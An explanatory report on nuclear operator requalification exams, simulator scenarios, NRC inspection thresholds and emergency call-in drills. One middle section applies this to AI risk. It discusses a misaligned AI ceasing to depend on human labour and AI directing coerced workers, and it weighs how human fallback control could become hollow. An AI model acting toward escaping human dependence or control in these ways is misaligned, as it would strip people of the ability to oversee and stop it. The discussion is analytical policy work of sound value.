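# Testing Operator Competence at Nuclear Plants: Requalification Exams, Unannounced Drills and Force-on-Force Exercises

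## What does a competence test check that a headcount does not?

Nuclear power plants run day and night with crews of operators, armed guards on site and an emergency organisation on call. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, sets rules on how many of these people must be there and also tests what they can do. Control room operators take recurring requalification exams, the emergency organisation runs drills, and guards try to stop a mock attack in a force-on-force exercise.

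A control room can have enough operators on its staffing record and still fail a competence test. In May 1990, NRC examiners tested 20 operators at Brunswick, a two-reactor plant in North Carolina then run by Carolina Power and Light, both individually and as four crews of five on a simulator. Seven operators and one crew passed, according to the NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*, a periodic review of how well the company was running the plant. After a follow-up evaluation that month, only two crews were fit for duty. The company shut both reactors for 21 days to retrain its operators, but in June one of three crews and five of 21 operators still failed. Brunswick restarted with four satisfactory crews, the minimum, and ran on four shifts for six weeks until a fifth crew qualified.

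Three of the four crews lost control of major plant parameters on the simulator, according to the NRC's *Summary of Requalification Program Deficiencies* (1990). In a scenario where the reactor fails to shut down when it should, two crews let cold water into the vessel much too fast. In a boiling-water reactor like Brunswick's, colder water speeds up the chain reaction, so power rose when the crews most needed to bring it down.

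A staffing record would have shown none of this. The company had recently added an extra operator to every shift, and the NRC judged that this was helping to catch faulty instruments. Inspectors found the operators' manner in the control room appropriate and their shift handovers detailed. The company's own assessment programmes had missed the problem too, which the NRC called "disturbing". The industry's programmes had also missed it. By August 1990 the NRC had found ten of 79 requalification programmes unsatisfactory, and Brunswick's was the only one of the ten accredited by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's standards body.

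Brunswick was an extreme case. By the NRC's count, 237 of 1,795 operators, or about 13 percent, failed the exam between October 1988 and November 1990. All 237 held licences, so a headcount would have included them.

### Four facts that come apart

Much of the confusion about whether people are "in control" of a plant comes from failing to distinguish whether they are present, competent, authorized to act, and actually exercising control.

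Presence means that the staff are there, and it can fail however competent they are. Brunswick is again an example. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed near-misses at American plants in 2010 and found that Brunswick's owner had declared an emergency and then failed to staff its emergency response teams in the required time. Presence is also easy to write into a rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), an operator at a power reactor keeps an active licence by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter.

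Competence means that the staff can do the task. It comes in degrees, which a headcount does not measure. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a written exam and an annual operating test in a separate clause from the shift rule, and meeting the shift rule does not guarantee a pass. When Brunswick's Unit 2 shut down automatically on 27 September 1990, after the retraining, the NRC found that the operators carried out their emergency procedures and handled the important plant parameters well. In another shutdown of the same reactor a month earlier, they had watched the right parameters but lacked fine control of the systems, and they had reported the event inadequately.

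Authority, in the sense used here, is a fact about machinery: the equipment obeys the staff over the automation. A licence or a line in a procedure gives a person legal authority, which is a different thing and may have no effect on a valve. Interlocks make the difference visible. An interlock is automatic logic that blocks a command until certain conditions hold. In the 1990 exam some Brunswick operators could not switch a cooling system into the mode they needed because, as the NRC explained, they did not understand its interlocks. Their problem was knowledge. But suppose that an operator understood the interlock perfectly, judged that the plant needed cooling, and found the conditions unmet. That operator would be competent and the equipment would still refuse. (Designers usually have good reasons for such refusals. Missing authority is not always a defect.)

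Exercised control means that the staff's decisions determine what happens, which working controls alone do not guarantee. At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, several operators taking the exam did not know that a timer had started on the automatic depressurization system, which opens valves to lower the reactor's pressure unless someone holds it off. While they were unaware of the timer, their decisions did not affect whether the valves would open. Distraction can have the same effect. At Turkey Point in Florida, shift supervisors became so absorbed in carrying out the emergency plan that they neglected the shift and did not notice that the simulated plant had deteriorated past the emergency level they had declared.

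Each of the four can be present without the one before it. The Brunswick crews that flooded the simulated reactor with cold water had plenty of authority. They were able to flood it because the injection systems responded to their commands.

A headcount checks only that people are present. A competence test also checks whether they can do the job, by having them perform it instead of reading their files. It is harder to tell how much a pass shows about whether they have authority or exercise control, since a crew can do well on a simulator whose automation happens to leave them in charge.

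### Who faces the tests

In this report, "licensee" means the company that holds a plant's licence, and "licensed operator" means the individual, whom the federal rules on operators call the licensee. The licensee employs or hires the staff, trains them and does much of the testing. The NRC approves the requalification programme, inspects it and can intervene. Its inspectors watch operators during exams, in training and in the real control room, and judge how well the licensee evaluates them, according to the inspection procedure the NRC issued in December 2024 (NRC 2024).

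The requalification exam tests licensed operators, both those who work the controls and the senior operators who direct them. Part of it normally takes place on a plant-referenced simulator, a replica of the plant's own control room driven by a computer model of that plant. Emergency drills test the shift crew, who must recognise an emergency and call for support, and the technical, repair and management staff who come in to help the control room. Force-on-force exercises test the guards, who must keep a mock adversary from reaching enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The attackers have the numbers, weapons and tactics of the design-basis threat, the attack that regulations require a plant to be able to defeat.

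The target sets that guards protect can include operator actions as well as pumps and cables, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Guards may keep attackers out while an operator fails at the one action the defence plan relied on, so passing each group separately doesn't establish that the plant as a whole would cope.

When inspectors identify a deficiency, they record a finding and grade it Green, White, Yellow or Red, in rising order of significance. The grades can seem mild for the failures they cover. KNKX, a public radio station in Washington state, reported that 15 of 51 control room operators at the Northwest's only nuclear plant had failed part of their requalification exams and that two of eight crews had failed on the simulator. The finding was graded Green, presumably partly because the operators had retrained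 and passed before they went back on duty.

### Why the question arises for AI

Some writers on AI risk hope that the need for human labour would restrain a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that killing everybody would be suicide for the AI, because people staff power plants, replace their broken parts and manufacture the processors AI runs on, which last only about five to seven years. Institutions may depend on people in a similar way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) attributes the rough alignment between states and their citizens to states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and notes that the people in security forces can refuse an order.

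Nobody knows how long AI's dependence on humans will last. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, wrote in January 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, that a population of AIs able to sustain itself with no living humans is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts his median at 50 years. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to keep it going. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal model in which the AI's gains from trading with humans fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. In one of the paper's computed examples, a small group controls what the AI depends on, so humanity at large may not hold the leverage this dependence gives, even while it lasts.

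If human labour is a brake, one response is to keep it on deliberately. Lee made the clearest case for this in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023). He proposed protecting power plants and factories from hacking, going slowly with robots and military drones, and running safety-critical systems on physically separate networks controlled by on-site workers. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* proposes a more sweeping restriction, keeping AI out of aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and robot bodies.

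Lee's best supporting example also shows that such a policy would have to secure workers' skills and usable equipment as well as their presence. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, and utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. They could do this because they were on hand, knew how to run the grid without its usual software, and had switches that still worked. A rule that required only their presence would have secured the least useful of these three things.

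Cotra raised the opposite case, in which an AI population lives off people doing unskilled physical work, who wear cameras on their heads and take the AI's directions through earpieces. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he expected it to take tens of millions of workers and hoped they would not put up with it. By headcount, humans would be running that society's power plants, and they might even be good at their jobs, but they would control nothing. Cotra adds that once only thousands or hundreds of humans are needed, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

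Anyone required to staff such posts would also have reasons to fill them in name only. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate as soon as they can, because automation is faster and cheaper, and she doubts that regulation would delay them by more than a couple of years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as an unstable equilibrium and warns of a drift towards a "Hollow Economy", with much measured activity but little human control. An organisation can reach that state without breaking any rule. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it no longer has a workable alternative.

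Together, these points suggest that a company that must keep operators in the control room, but loses money whenever they slow the automation down, can comply most cheaply by paying people just to sit there. A state in an arms race would face the same temptation with its soldiers. This is a small inference from the drift and competitive pressure these authors describe. None of them argues outright that firms or states would keep staff for show to satisfy a rule.

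*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the closest thing to a published remedy. It is about whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. It distinguishes "real" fallback, which staff have drilled and leaders have watched, from "fake" fallback, which exists in slide decks. The post focuses on chemical manufacturing, where the question is already practical because an AI controlled part of a plant for 35 days in one field test, with independent safety systems still ready to shut it down. It proposes that plants measure how long staff take to reach safe manual control, how many errors they make without AI, and what share of them have taken part in an AI-off drill.

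Those are competence tests, and the post recommends them partly to guard against the slow loss of human control. But nobody appears to have proposed them as the check on a policy like Lee's. Under such a policy, people stay at a power plant to limit what a misaligned AI could do, and the plant's operator may prefer that they be there only for show. The post mostly imagines institutions that want to learn whether their fallback works, whereas at Brunswick it took outside examiners to find out.

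## How does a licensed operator's requalification exam work?

At Brunswick the examiners came from the NRC. Since 1994, licensees have normally examined their own operators. Their training staff write the questions, run the simulator and grade the crews.

Section 55.59 of the eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), the online text of the federal rules, requires each licensed operator to complete a requalification programme of no more than 24 months and pass a comprehensive written exam and an annual operating test. Each new programme must promptly follow the last, so the cycle repeats for as long as the person holds a licence.

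The NRC interprets "annual" as once each calendar year and wants the written exam given at least once per programme, preferably near the end, according to its *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). Inspectors used this procedure, which includes checklists of what a good exam should contain, until a successor replaced it in May 2026.

Most plants split the 24 months into training cycles, and one crew after another goes through the same cycle in successive weeks. Licensees typically give the operating test alone near the midpoint, then the operating test and the written exam together near the end. People who hold licences but work elsewhere in the company also take these tests. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) explains that this is because a licensee could put them on shift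 immediately or after a short period of supervised work.

The written exam draws on 14 subjects, from reactor theory to radiation safety, with seven more for senior operators. Some of the Brunswick operators had trouble with one of the 14, which covers the interlocks, failure modes, and automatic and manual features of the control and safety systems. Inspectors expect at least 30 questions. They count a question as flawed if it is far too easy or too hard, if its wording gives away the answer, or if it asks only for a fact that anyone could look up in a document it names.

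### What the operating test contains

The operating test begins with job performance measures, in which an operator carries out a single task, such as starting a backup cooling pump, in front of an evaluator. The evaluator has a written standard that lists the steps, marks the critical ones and sets a time for completing the task. Each operator does at least five of these measures, with two in the simulator or control room, two out in the plant and one in any of these places.

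At least 40 percent of the tasks, or two in a set of five, must be "alternate path", meaning that a fault forces the operator to reach the goal another way. In the pump example, the pump trips as it starts and the operator has to line up a different one. Without such faults, the test could be reduced to following a list. Inspectors also object to single-step tasks, which are probably too easy, and to tasks with more than 30 steps or 45 minutes of work, which are probably too hard.

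Each operator then works through at least two simulator scenarios as part of a crew. The 2024 checklists call for at least five malfunctions in every scenario, one of them after the crew has entered the emergency procedures. Each scenario also needs two abnormal events, one major transient (a large disturbance such as a loss of coolant), one emergency procedure beyond the one for an ordinary shutdown, one use of the technical specifications (the operating limits in the plant's licence), and two critical tasks. An event counts only if the operators have to do something that an evaluator can verify against a standard.

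These numbers come from inspectors' checklists, not from the federal rules, and the NRC made clear in 2024 that the standard is the training programme it has approved for each plant. The checklists also allow flaws in up to 20 percent of the items, and a missing event counts as only one flaw. Suppose that four scenarios contain 40 sound events between them, and that one of the four has no critical tasks. The missing tasks count as two flaws in 42 items, or under 5 percent, so the test passes the check, though an experienced inspector would presumably object anyway.

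An operator who fails normally comes off shift, retrains and takes a new test. The federal rule is less strict than this practice, since under it the NRC "may" require additional training, and evidence of it, before the operator returns to licensed duties. Licensees handle most failures under their own programmes, and inspectors check afterwards that the retraining and retest took place.

The retest must match the part the operator failed, with at least 30 questions for a written exam, five job performance measures for a failure on those, and two full scenarios for a simulator failure. An individual who failed within a crew exam may sometimes be given one or more job performance measures instead. No item may be an exact copy of the original. In a scenario or a job performance measure, the change must be large enough to alter what the operator has to do. A written question may be reused with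 one condition and one answer choice changed, so it may be fairly easy to recognize for an operator who has just retrained on that subject.

### Critical tasks, and one scenario from first alarm to grading

A crew can make many small mistakes and still pass, but it must perform certain actions, called critical tasks, correctly. The NRC's manual for examiners, NUREG-1021, covers how to choose these tasks. Revision 12 of the manual introduced a new method, and in October 2022, after the first months of use, the agency added five questions and answers on the subject to its *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), a running list of queries from the industry.

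Broadly, an action counts as critical if it meets four conditions. First, omitting it or doing it wrongly would seriously harm safety, for instance by damaging one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material. Second, the crew receives a cue that the action is needed. Third, an evaluator can measure success against a limit set beforehand, such as a temperature or an automatic action that must not occur. Fourth, the plant responds in a way that the crew can see. Inspectors treat it as a flaw if a trivial task is marked as critical, which can fail a good crew, or if an essential task is left unmarked, which can let a bad crew pass.

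The following scenario is invented, for a boiling-water reactor like Brunswick's, and meets each of the minimums.

| Event | What the crew should do | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| A water-level instrument drifts | Compare it with the other channels, declare it failed, apply the technical specifications | Malfunction; use of technical specifications |
| A pump that circulates water through the core trips | Follow the abnormal procedure and steady the power | Malfunction; abnormal event |
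| Air leaks into the condenser | Reduce power, then shut the reactor down before vacuum reaches its limit | Malfunction; abnormal event |
| Most control rods fail to go in | Enter the emergency procedure for a failed shutdown | Malfunction; major transient; further emergency procedure |
| The first boron pump does not start | Start the second | Malfunction after entry into the emergency procedures |

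The first three events are moderate, so the evaluators have time to watch how the crew communicates and uses its procedures. Then an operator presses the shutdown buttons, but reactor power barely falls. The poor vacuum has closed off the turbine and its condenser, so the reactor's steam blows into the suppression pool, a large pool of water inside the containment. The pool begins to heat up.

Under the emergency procedure, the crew deliberately lets the water level in the reactor drop to lower the power. But low water can start the timer on the automatic depressurization system, the one that several Limerick operators missed. If the timer runs out, the pressure collapses and low-pressure pumps can flood the core with cold water, making power surge as it did for two of the Brunswick crews. So the first critical task is to block the system before it opens the valves.

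The second critical task is to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons and shuts down the chain reaction, before the suppression pool reaches the procedure's temperature limit. The failed pump makes this harder. The rising pool temperature is the cue to inject, and the crew can confirm success by seeing the boron tank level and reactor power fall.

The evaluators grade both the crew and its individual members. If nobody blocks the depressurization and the valves open, the crew has missed a critical task and fails. Suppose instead that the operator at the boron controls starts the first pump, doesn't notice that it has stopped, and reports that boron is going in. The supervisor looks at the tank level and orders the second pump started in time. The crew has completed its task, but the evaluators have good grounds to fail that operator individually. A supervisor who applied the wrong technical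 specification to the drifting instrument forty minutes earlier would probably get a mark against them and some retraining. How such errors add up to a failure depends on the plant's programme.

Judgement also matters at other points. NRC examiners have some latitude to fail an applicant for a first licence who has passing marks, according to the NRC's list of questions. In requalification, the licensee's evaluators hold a critique after each scenario, and NRC inspectors who have watched it decide whether they agree with each pass or fail.

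In the first critical task, the operators exercise authority in the sense used earlier by stopping an automatic system from acting. They can do this because the simulator reproduces a switch that designers put in the real control room. A scenario can test whether the crew uses such a switch in time, but not whether the plant has one everywhere it needs one.

### How closely must the simulator match the plant?

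Section 55.46 of the federal rules requires a plant-referenced simulator to respond as the plant would be expected to, both to the operators' inputs and to normal, transient and accident conditions. If the simulated pool heated up too slowly, for example, a slow crew would pass. The simulator must be complete and accurate enough for the tasks in the operating test and for whichever of 27 listed manipulations and events apply to the plant's design. The list includes an ordinary startup, a broken steam line and a malfunction of an automatic system that controls the chain reaction.

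This standard is functional and sets no percentages. Licensees get those from an industry standard on simulators, though they don't all commit to the same edition. The eCFR also limits the requirement to conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond", so the exam cannot test an accident that the model's builders left out, however likely it is. The simulator must reproduce the plant's most recent fuel load when trainees use it to gain the experience they need for a first licence, but the rule does not require this for requalification tests.

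Licensees must test the simulator throughout its life, correct the discrepancies they find and show the NRC any failures that remain uncorrected at the time of an exam. The NRC grades simulator problems Green, meaning of very low significance, unless they are connected with an actual operator error, because stress, available time, procedures and experience also affect how people perform. Crews could therefore learn the wrong response from a simulator for years, and the problem could still be graded Green until someone made the mistake at the real controls, although the rule is a sensible way to apportion blame after an error.

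### Keeping the exam secret

Operators know the date of their requalification exam in advance, but its content is kept secret. Crews take the exam in successive weeks, so those who go first could tell the others what to expect.

Section 55.49 forbids any activity that compromises the integrity of an exam. An activity counts, regardless of intent, if it affected the fair and consistent running of the test or would have done so had it not been detected. To check compliance, inspectors look at whether the licensee locks the simulator, controls the paperwork and separates those who have finished an item from those who have yet to take it. Licensed operators who help to write or run an exam must not be tested on the same items in their own exam.

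A plant may repeat some items from week to week, as long as less than 50 percent of the written questions, job performance measures and scenario events have already appeared in the same training cycle. This is surprisingly generous compared with exams for a first licence, where the NRC does not let a plant reuse job performance measures and scenarios even on the following day, even if applicants have signed a confidentiality agreement. The NRC calls this ban the most effective way to reduce the risk of a leak. By the same reasoning, a requalification crew tested in the last week of a cycle takes a weaker test than the crew tested in the first, because it could have heard about nearly half the items.

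The precautions also guard mainly against accidental disclosure of the exam. When asked about hacking, the NRC said it expects licensees writing a first-licence exam to have reasonable computer security, but not to defend against wilful acts. It also said a locked exam room can have removable ceiling tiles, though exam writers should consider using a locked cabinet at night. These precautions suit a workforce of mostly honest people with careless habits, but would be a poor fit for an organisation with a strong reason to want its staff to pass.

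Grading a breach is difficult because results from a leaked exam can't show who would have failed without the leak. In one case, several security problems affected most or all of a plant's licensed operators. Inspectors had no evidence that anyone would otherwise have failed, or that anyone had made an error in the plant, but they used statistics and judgement to grade the finding White. Excessive repetition at another plant was graded Green after an analysis showed that operators had scored about as well on the repeated parts as on exams without repetition.

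### When too many operators fail

After each round of exams, an NRC examiner collects the results and calculates the individual failure rate, which is the share of tested operators who failed any part, and the crew failure rate, which is the share of tested crews that failed in the simulator. If either rate exceeds 20 percent, the NRC treats it as a performance deficiency, though typically not as a violation of the rules. At 40 percent the finding moves from Green to White, which brings a supplemental inspection.

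At a plant with 48 licensed operators in eight crews, nine individual failures (18.75 percent) bring no finding, and the nine operators retrain. A tenth failure raises the rate to 20.8 percent and results in a Green finding. A White finding takes 20 failures, or 41.7 percent. For crews, one failure (12.5 percent) brings no finding, two or three (25 or 37.5 percent) result in Green, and four (50 percent) result in White.

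The plant in Washington state that KNKX reported on had failure rates of 29 percent for operators and 25 percent for crews. Both rates fall between the two thresholds and would earn a Green, which is what the plant received. At Brunswick in May 1990, 65 percent of operators and 75 percent of crews failed, far above the threshold for White. A failure rate of 50 percent is also one of the triggers for a full inspection of a plant's training. The national failure rate at the time, about 13 percent, would have been below the first threshold.

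The NRC says it based the 20 and 40 percent failure thresholds on expert judgement. The lower one is meant to keep isolated problems out of inspection reports, and the higher one is simply its double. The agency adds that operating experience has shown the thresholds to work, but it gives no data. A plant where 19 percent of operators fail may have no finding, so a reader of the findings sees only the bad years.

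Chance also affects the crew failure rate much more than the individual failure rate. If every operator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the example plant would cross the 20 percent threshold for individuals in about 2 percent of exam rounds. If every crew had the same independent chance, the plant would cross the threshold for crews in about 19 percent of rounds, because only two of its eight crews would have to fail. Real operators share instructors and habits, so their results are not independent and the true figures would differ. Still, two failed crews are much weaker evidence of a bad training programme than ten failed individuals, even though either result crosses the 20 percent threshold.

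The grading is based on the assumption that operators' performance in the plant can be inferred from their performance on exams run by the licensee. NRC staff took this position in *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2011), comparing the exams to the periodic tests that engineers use, in part, to judge equipment. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because operators can study for an exam and their crews know the date months in advance.

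### The 2026 cuts to inspection

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a much smaller programme of baseline inspections, which every plant receives (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). Together with earlier changes, it cuts direct inspection hours by 38 percent. NRC staff had described this as the most substantial change since the current oversight system began in 2000.

Under the 2024 procedure, inspectors at a typical site watched operators in the real control room four times a year and in training or exams another four times. The procedure budgeted 16 hours a year for each type of observation. Inspectors also spent about two hours a year on the exam results. Every second year, a team of at least two spent about 96 hours reviewing the whole requalification programme, including at least ten job performance measures and four scenarios. The 2026 changes drop the separate control-room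 observations, halve the training observations and narrow the biennial review. If each observation still takes as long as before, the first two changes remove 48 of roughly 164 inspection hours over two years.

The NRC staff made its case in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Congress had told the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 had required it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff argued that plants had also become safer. The yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage) has fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years. Since 2020, automatic and manual emergency shutdowns have occurred at about half their early rate, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than Green has been about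 70 percent lower since 2015 than before.

The fall in serious findings is good evidence that the plants are safer, but weaker evidence about the operators. The staff themselves attribute much of the fall to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous, and some of it to revised thresholds for security findings. Crews at plants with fewer emergencies also get less practice handling them, which if anything makes the exam more important. The improvement happened under the old level of inspection, so it cannot show how operators will perform under the new one.

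Dropping the control-room observations is the change hardest to reconcile with the NRC's own recent thinking. In these observations, inspectors watched operators run the real reactor as part of the requalification inspection, and in December 2024 the NRC had expanded the part of the procedure that covers operators' performance in the actual plant. The loss is limited because the NRC still intends to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and they will still see the control room on their daily rounds. However, they will no longer have a set number of occasions to stay and assess the crew.

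Resident inspectors are also to help with requalification inspections, as schedules allow, though regional specialists have largely done this work. The 2024 procedure advised against expecting residents to review exam quality or security in depth, because they have limited time and varied experience with operator licensing. The commissioners evidently saw the problem, since they ordered initial and refresher training, as needed, for residents who take on specialists' work.

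At least one NRC staff member formally refused to concur with changes to a related test, which determines whether a deficiency is serious enough to record as a finding. The NRC kept the text of that objection out of the public record. The test matters for operators because the 20 percent line is a threshold of this type. The NRC reissued its process for grading requalification findings on 30 April 2026, through *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-016* (2026), and the requalification procedure itself on 1 May, according to its index of *Inspection Procedures*. The 20 and 40 percent lines come from the versions in force before then.

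The commissioners asked for an assessment of the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, with a target date of December 2028. They also told the staff that the programme could be adjusted again if safety performance declined significantly. Such a decline would be hard to notice among operators, because fewer observations and a higher threshold for findings would both reduce the number of findings, even if crews were getting worse. Exam results will still arrive every year, but the licensee itself will supply them.

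## How do emergency drills work, and how many are a real surprise?

Emergency drills test whether the engineers, radiation specialists and managers who are supposed to help the control room crew come in, and whether they can do their jobs once they arrive. A requalification exam begins with the whole crew already in the simulator, but a real emergency may begin at three in the morning, when the people who are supposed to help are asleep at home.

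A drill covers one part of the response, such as calling staff in or estimating the radiation dose downwind, while an exercise covers the whole response and includes state and local authorities. Every plant holds a full exercise once every two years. NRC inspectors watch the licensee, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the state and local authorities.

Licensees once also had to hold an exercise in the year between biennial exercises. The NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996) replaced that requirement with a looser duty to keep the organisation capable during the two-year interval, because the NRC wanted to give licensees more flexibility in how they did this. Much of the practice between exercises therefore now consists of drills.

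### From the first alarm to advice for the public

An exercise starts in the simulator, where the shift crew must recognise the emergency. American plants use four emergency classes: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Each has written triggers, called emergency action levels, such as a loss of power or a high radiation reading. The shift manager declares the class when the plant reaches a trigger, and the rest of the response follows from that declaration.

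| Step | When the clock starts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the event | The instruments show that the plant has reached a trigger | 15 minutes |
| Notify state and local authorities | The shift manager declares the class | 15 minutes |
| Staff the emergency centres | The shift manager declares an alert or higher | Set in each plant's emergency plan, typically 60 to 90 minutes |
| Recommend protective action | Staff have the data that call for it | A goal of 15 minutes, then 15 more to notify the authorities |

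Notification is the easiest of these to time. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), which inspectors have used since July, a licensee passes if the authorities learn at least the emergency class within 15 minutes. If the caller can't reach one county, the licensee has to note the delay, and inspectors treat it as a failure to comply if the cause was an outdated phone list.

Staffing takes longer because it involves several places. Engineers and managers go to a technical support centre, where they assess the damage and take over emergency duties from the control room. Repair teams gather in an operations support centre. A third group goes to an emergency operations facility, often some miles away, to take overall command and deal with outside authorities, and a fourth briefs the press. Staffing time is measured until the person in each position is ready to take over its work, so arriving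 on site is not enough.

Repair teams only simulate repairs, since they cannot touch the equipment of a working plant. A team gets its briefing, goes to the right location, shows where it would find its tools and protective gear, and talks through the job. The controllers, who run the exercise, are supposed to give players only "earned" information. For example, a technician has to go to the right spot and take a radiation reading rather than ask what it would be.

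In a general emergency, the licensee also has to recommend what the public should do. Staff may start from a default, such as evacuating everyone within two miles and those within five miles downwind, and revise it as dose estimates come in. State or local officials make the decision. The licensee and the authorities occasionally run their parts of an exercise on different days, and the NRC then allows the licensee's own staff to play the officials by phone. This tests whether the licensee sends the recommendation, but not how officials respond to it.

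The licensee grades the exercise first. NRC inspectors withhold their observations until the licensee has finished its critique and presented it to senior management, then check whether the licensee caught the weaknesses they saw. A weakness that the licensee missed counts for more than one it found, because, as the NRC (2026) writes in its procedure for drills, poor performance "is not necessarily a regulatory issue" if the licensee records and corrects it. This is a reasonable way to encourage candour, but it also means that an exercise can go badly without resulting in a finding.

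A good performance in an exercise also shows little about the people who weren't in it. The NRC warns inspectors not to assume that a licensee has fixed a problem because one well-drilled team got it right. If a plant rotates four emergency teams through the exercise, NRC evaluators would see each team once every eight years.

### What the players know beforehand

An exercise can surprise people by its scenario, date or start time. The NRC takes care to keep the scenario secret but does little to conceal the date or start time.

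Players are not supposed to see the scenario before the exercise. Licensees send it to the NRC in advance, and the agency keeps it out of the public record until the exercise is over. Inspectors check that it differs reasonably from the exercises and larger drills of the past two years, according to the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026). During the exercise, inspectors must not leave papers lying about, and the NRC cautions them against "hovering" where a big decision is about to happen, because this could tip off the players.

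If participants learn the scenario in advance, the NRC may ask for a remedial exercise. It gives the example of a licensee that recently used much of the same scenario in a practice run with the same people. The agency decides case by case, based on how many people knew the scenario and which positions they held. Licensees can still hold a practice exercise before the graded one if the scenario is different enough.

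Keeping scenarios secret is of limited use if they all follow the same pattern. In 2011 the NRC changed its rules to require that drills and exercises include armed attacks and other variations, based on what it had learned since the attacks of September 2001. During an attack, operators may be unable to move around the site, and arriving staff may have to report elsewhere because the plant is closed to them.

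Participants know the date of an exercise in advance. About 45 days before it, the licensee, FEMA and the NRC's inspectors meet to go through the schedule for the exercise week. Players also attend briefings beforehand, as do resident inspectors who will take part. This notice is needed because a full exercise requires county officials, evaluators and often people from several agencies on the same day. But a licensee can also use it to refresh its training, check its equipment and make sure its best people are available.

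The two July 2026 procedures for exercises contain no check that any exercise starts at night or on a weekend. Some exercises also don't test how quickly staff could arrive from home, because the players are placed at or near their posts before the start. The NRC says that licensees should not normally "pre-stage" players in this way, but it allows this at some centres when the scenario is complex and time is short.

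The NRC tells its resident inspectors not to choose drills that the licensee performs for an outside audit, such as one by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly because staff may not act as they would in a real event. The same concern seems to apply when the NRC's own inspectors are watching.

### Who comes when the phone rings?

The call-in drill is the test most likely to catch people unprepared. The licensee sends a message to its emergency staff, often in the evening or at a weekend, and measures who answers and how fast. In a report-in drill, staff also have to travel to their posts. Mobilizing staff is a simple task, but the rest of the emergency response depends on it, and Brunswick's owner failed at it in a real emergency.

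Eskom, the South African state utility that runs the Koeberg nuclear plant, distinguishes between two kinds of drill. In the call-in drill described in its *KAG 001 Emergency Exercise Management and Assessment* (2024), standby staff receive a message outside working hours and have 15 minutes to phone a given number. The organisers then ring those who haven't called, and everyone must respond or be reachable within 35 minutes. In a "touch-the-wall" drill, staff must drive to their emergency centre within the time set for their position.

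A phone call shows little about whether staff could report for duty, because a radiation technician can confirm receipt from two hours away or after drinking. A touch-the-wall drill requires staff to drive to the site, which tests the distance, the roads, the site gate and whether they were fit to come. Standby staff still know that they are on standby, so the only surprise is which night the drill takes place.

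American inspectors accept either version, and also something weaker. Under the NRC's *Emergency Response Organization Staffing and Augmentation System* (2026), an inspector can judge the call-in process by any one of these:

- a real event or a drill in which people reported to their posts against the clock
- timed drills of other kinds, including unannounced call-in or report-in drills outside working hours
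- a check that enough emergency staff, or those on call, live within the necessary travel time

A licensee that relies on the last of these can do it without phoning anyone, using a list of addresses and a map. The result shows only how many people it has and how far away they live. The NRC expects more elsewhere in the same procedure, where inspectors check that licensees run the tests promised in their emergency plans and supplement call-in drills with report-in drills or checks of travel time.

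The choice of night can affect the result of a drill considerably, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a plant has to fill ten emergency positions within an hour, and any of four qualified people could fill each one. If each person has a 70 percent chance of being reachable, fit and close enough, each position has a 99.2 percent chance of being filled, and the chance of filling all ten is about 92 percent. On a holiday weekend, each person's chance might be 50 percent. Each position then has a 93.8 percent chance of being filled, and the chance of filling all ten drops to about 52 percent.

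The list of addresses would be the same for both nights. The calculation also treats absences as independent, which is optimistic because a storm or a blocked bridge would keep many people away at once. A drill on an ordinary Tuesday evening would not reveal most of these problems. Inspectors partly compensate by sampling rosters from recent weekends and holidays, concentrating on positions outside the normal control-room crew, such as chemistry and maintenance technicians.

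Responders must be qualified as well as on time, so the roster may list only people with current training for the position. Those who may need a respirator must be qualified to wear one and, if they wear glasses, must have a pair that fits inside it so they can read procedures while wearing it. Some licensees call everybody and give each position to the first qualified person to arrive, which avoids depending on a small duty team.

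The backup call-out system gets less attention. If a licensee has never tested or used it, the inspector may interview a few staff about how it works, "if time permits". There may well not be time, because the NRC budgets four to five hours every two years for the whole review of staffing and call-in, compared with 80 to 85 hours for the exercise. An older NRC procedure had inspectors observe a call-in drill themselves, but under the current one they mostly review the licensee's results.

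Very few of these tests are a real surprise. A call-in drill can come without warning at a bad hour, but the people called usually only have to answer or turn up. The full exercise requires them to make difficult decisions, but they have known the date for weeks. The NRC's current procedures don't require any test to combine an unknown date with an unknown scenario. Only real emergencies reliably combine the two, and inspectors review the call-in results from every one of them.

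### What can a score near 100 percent show?

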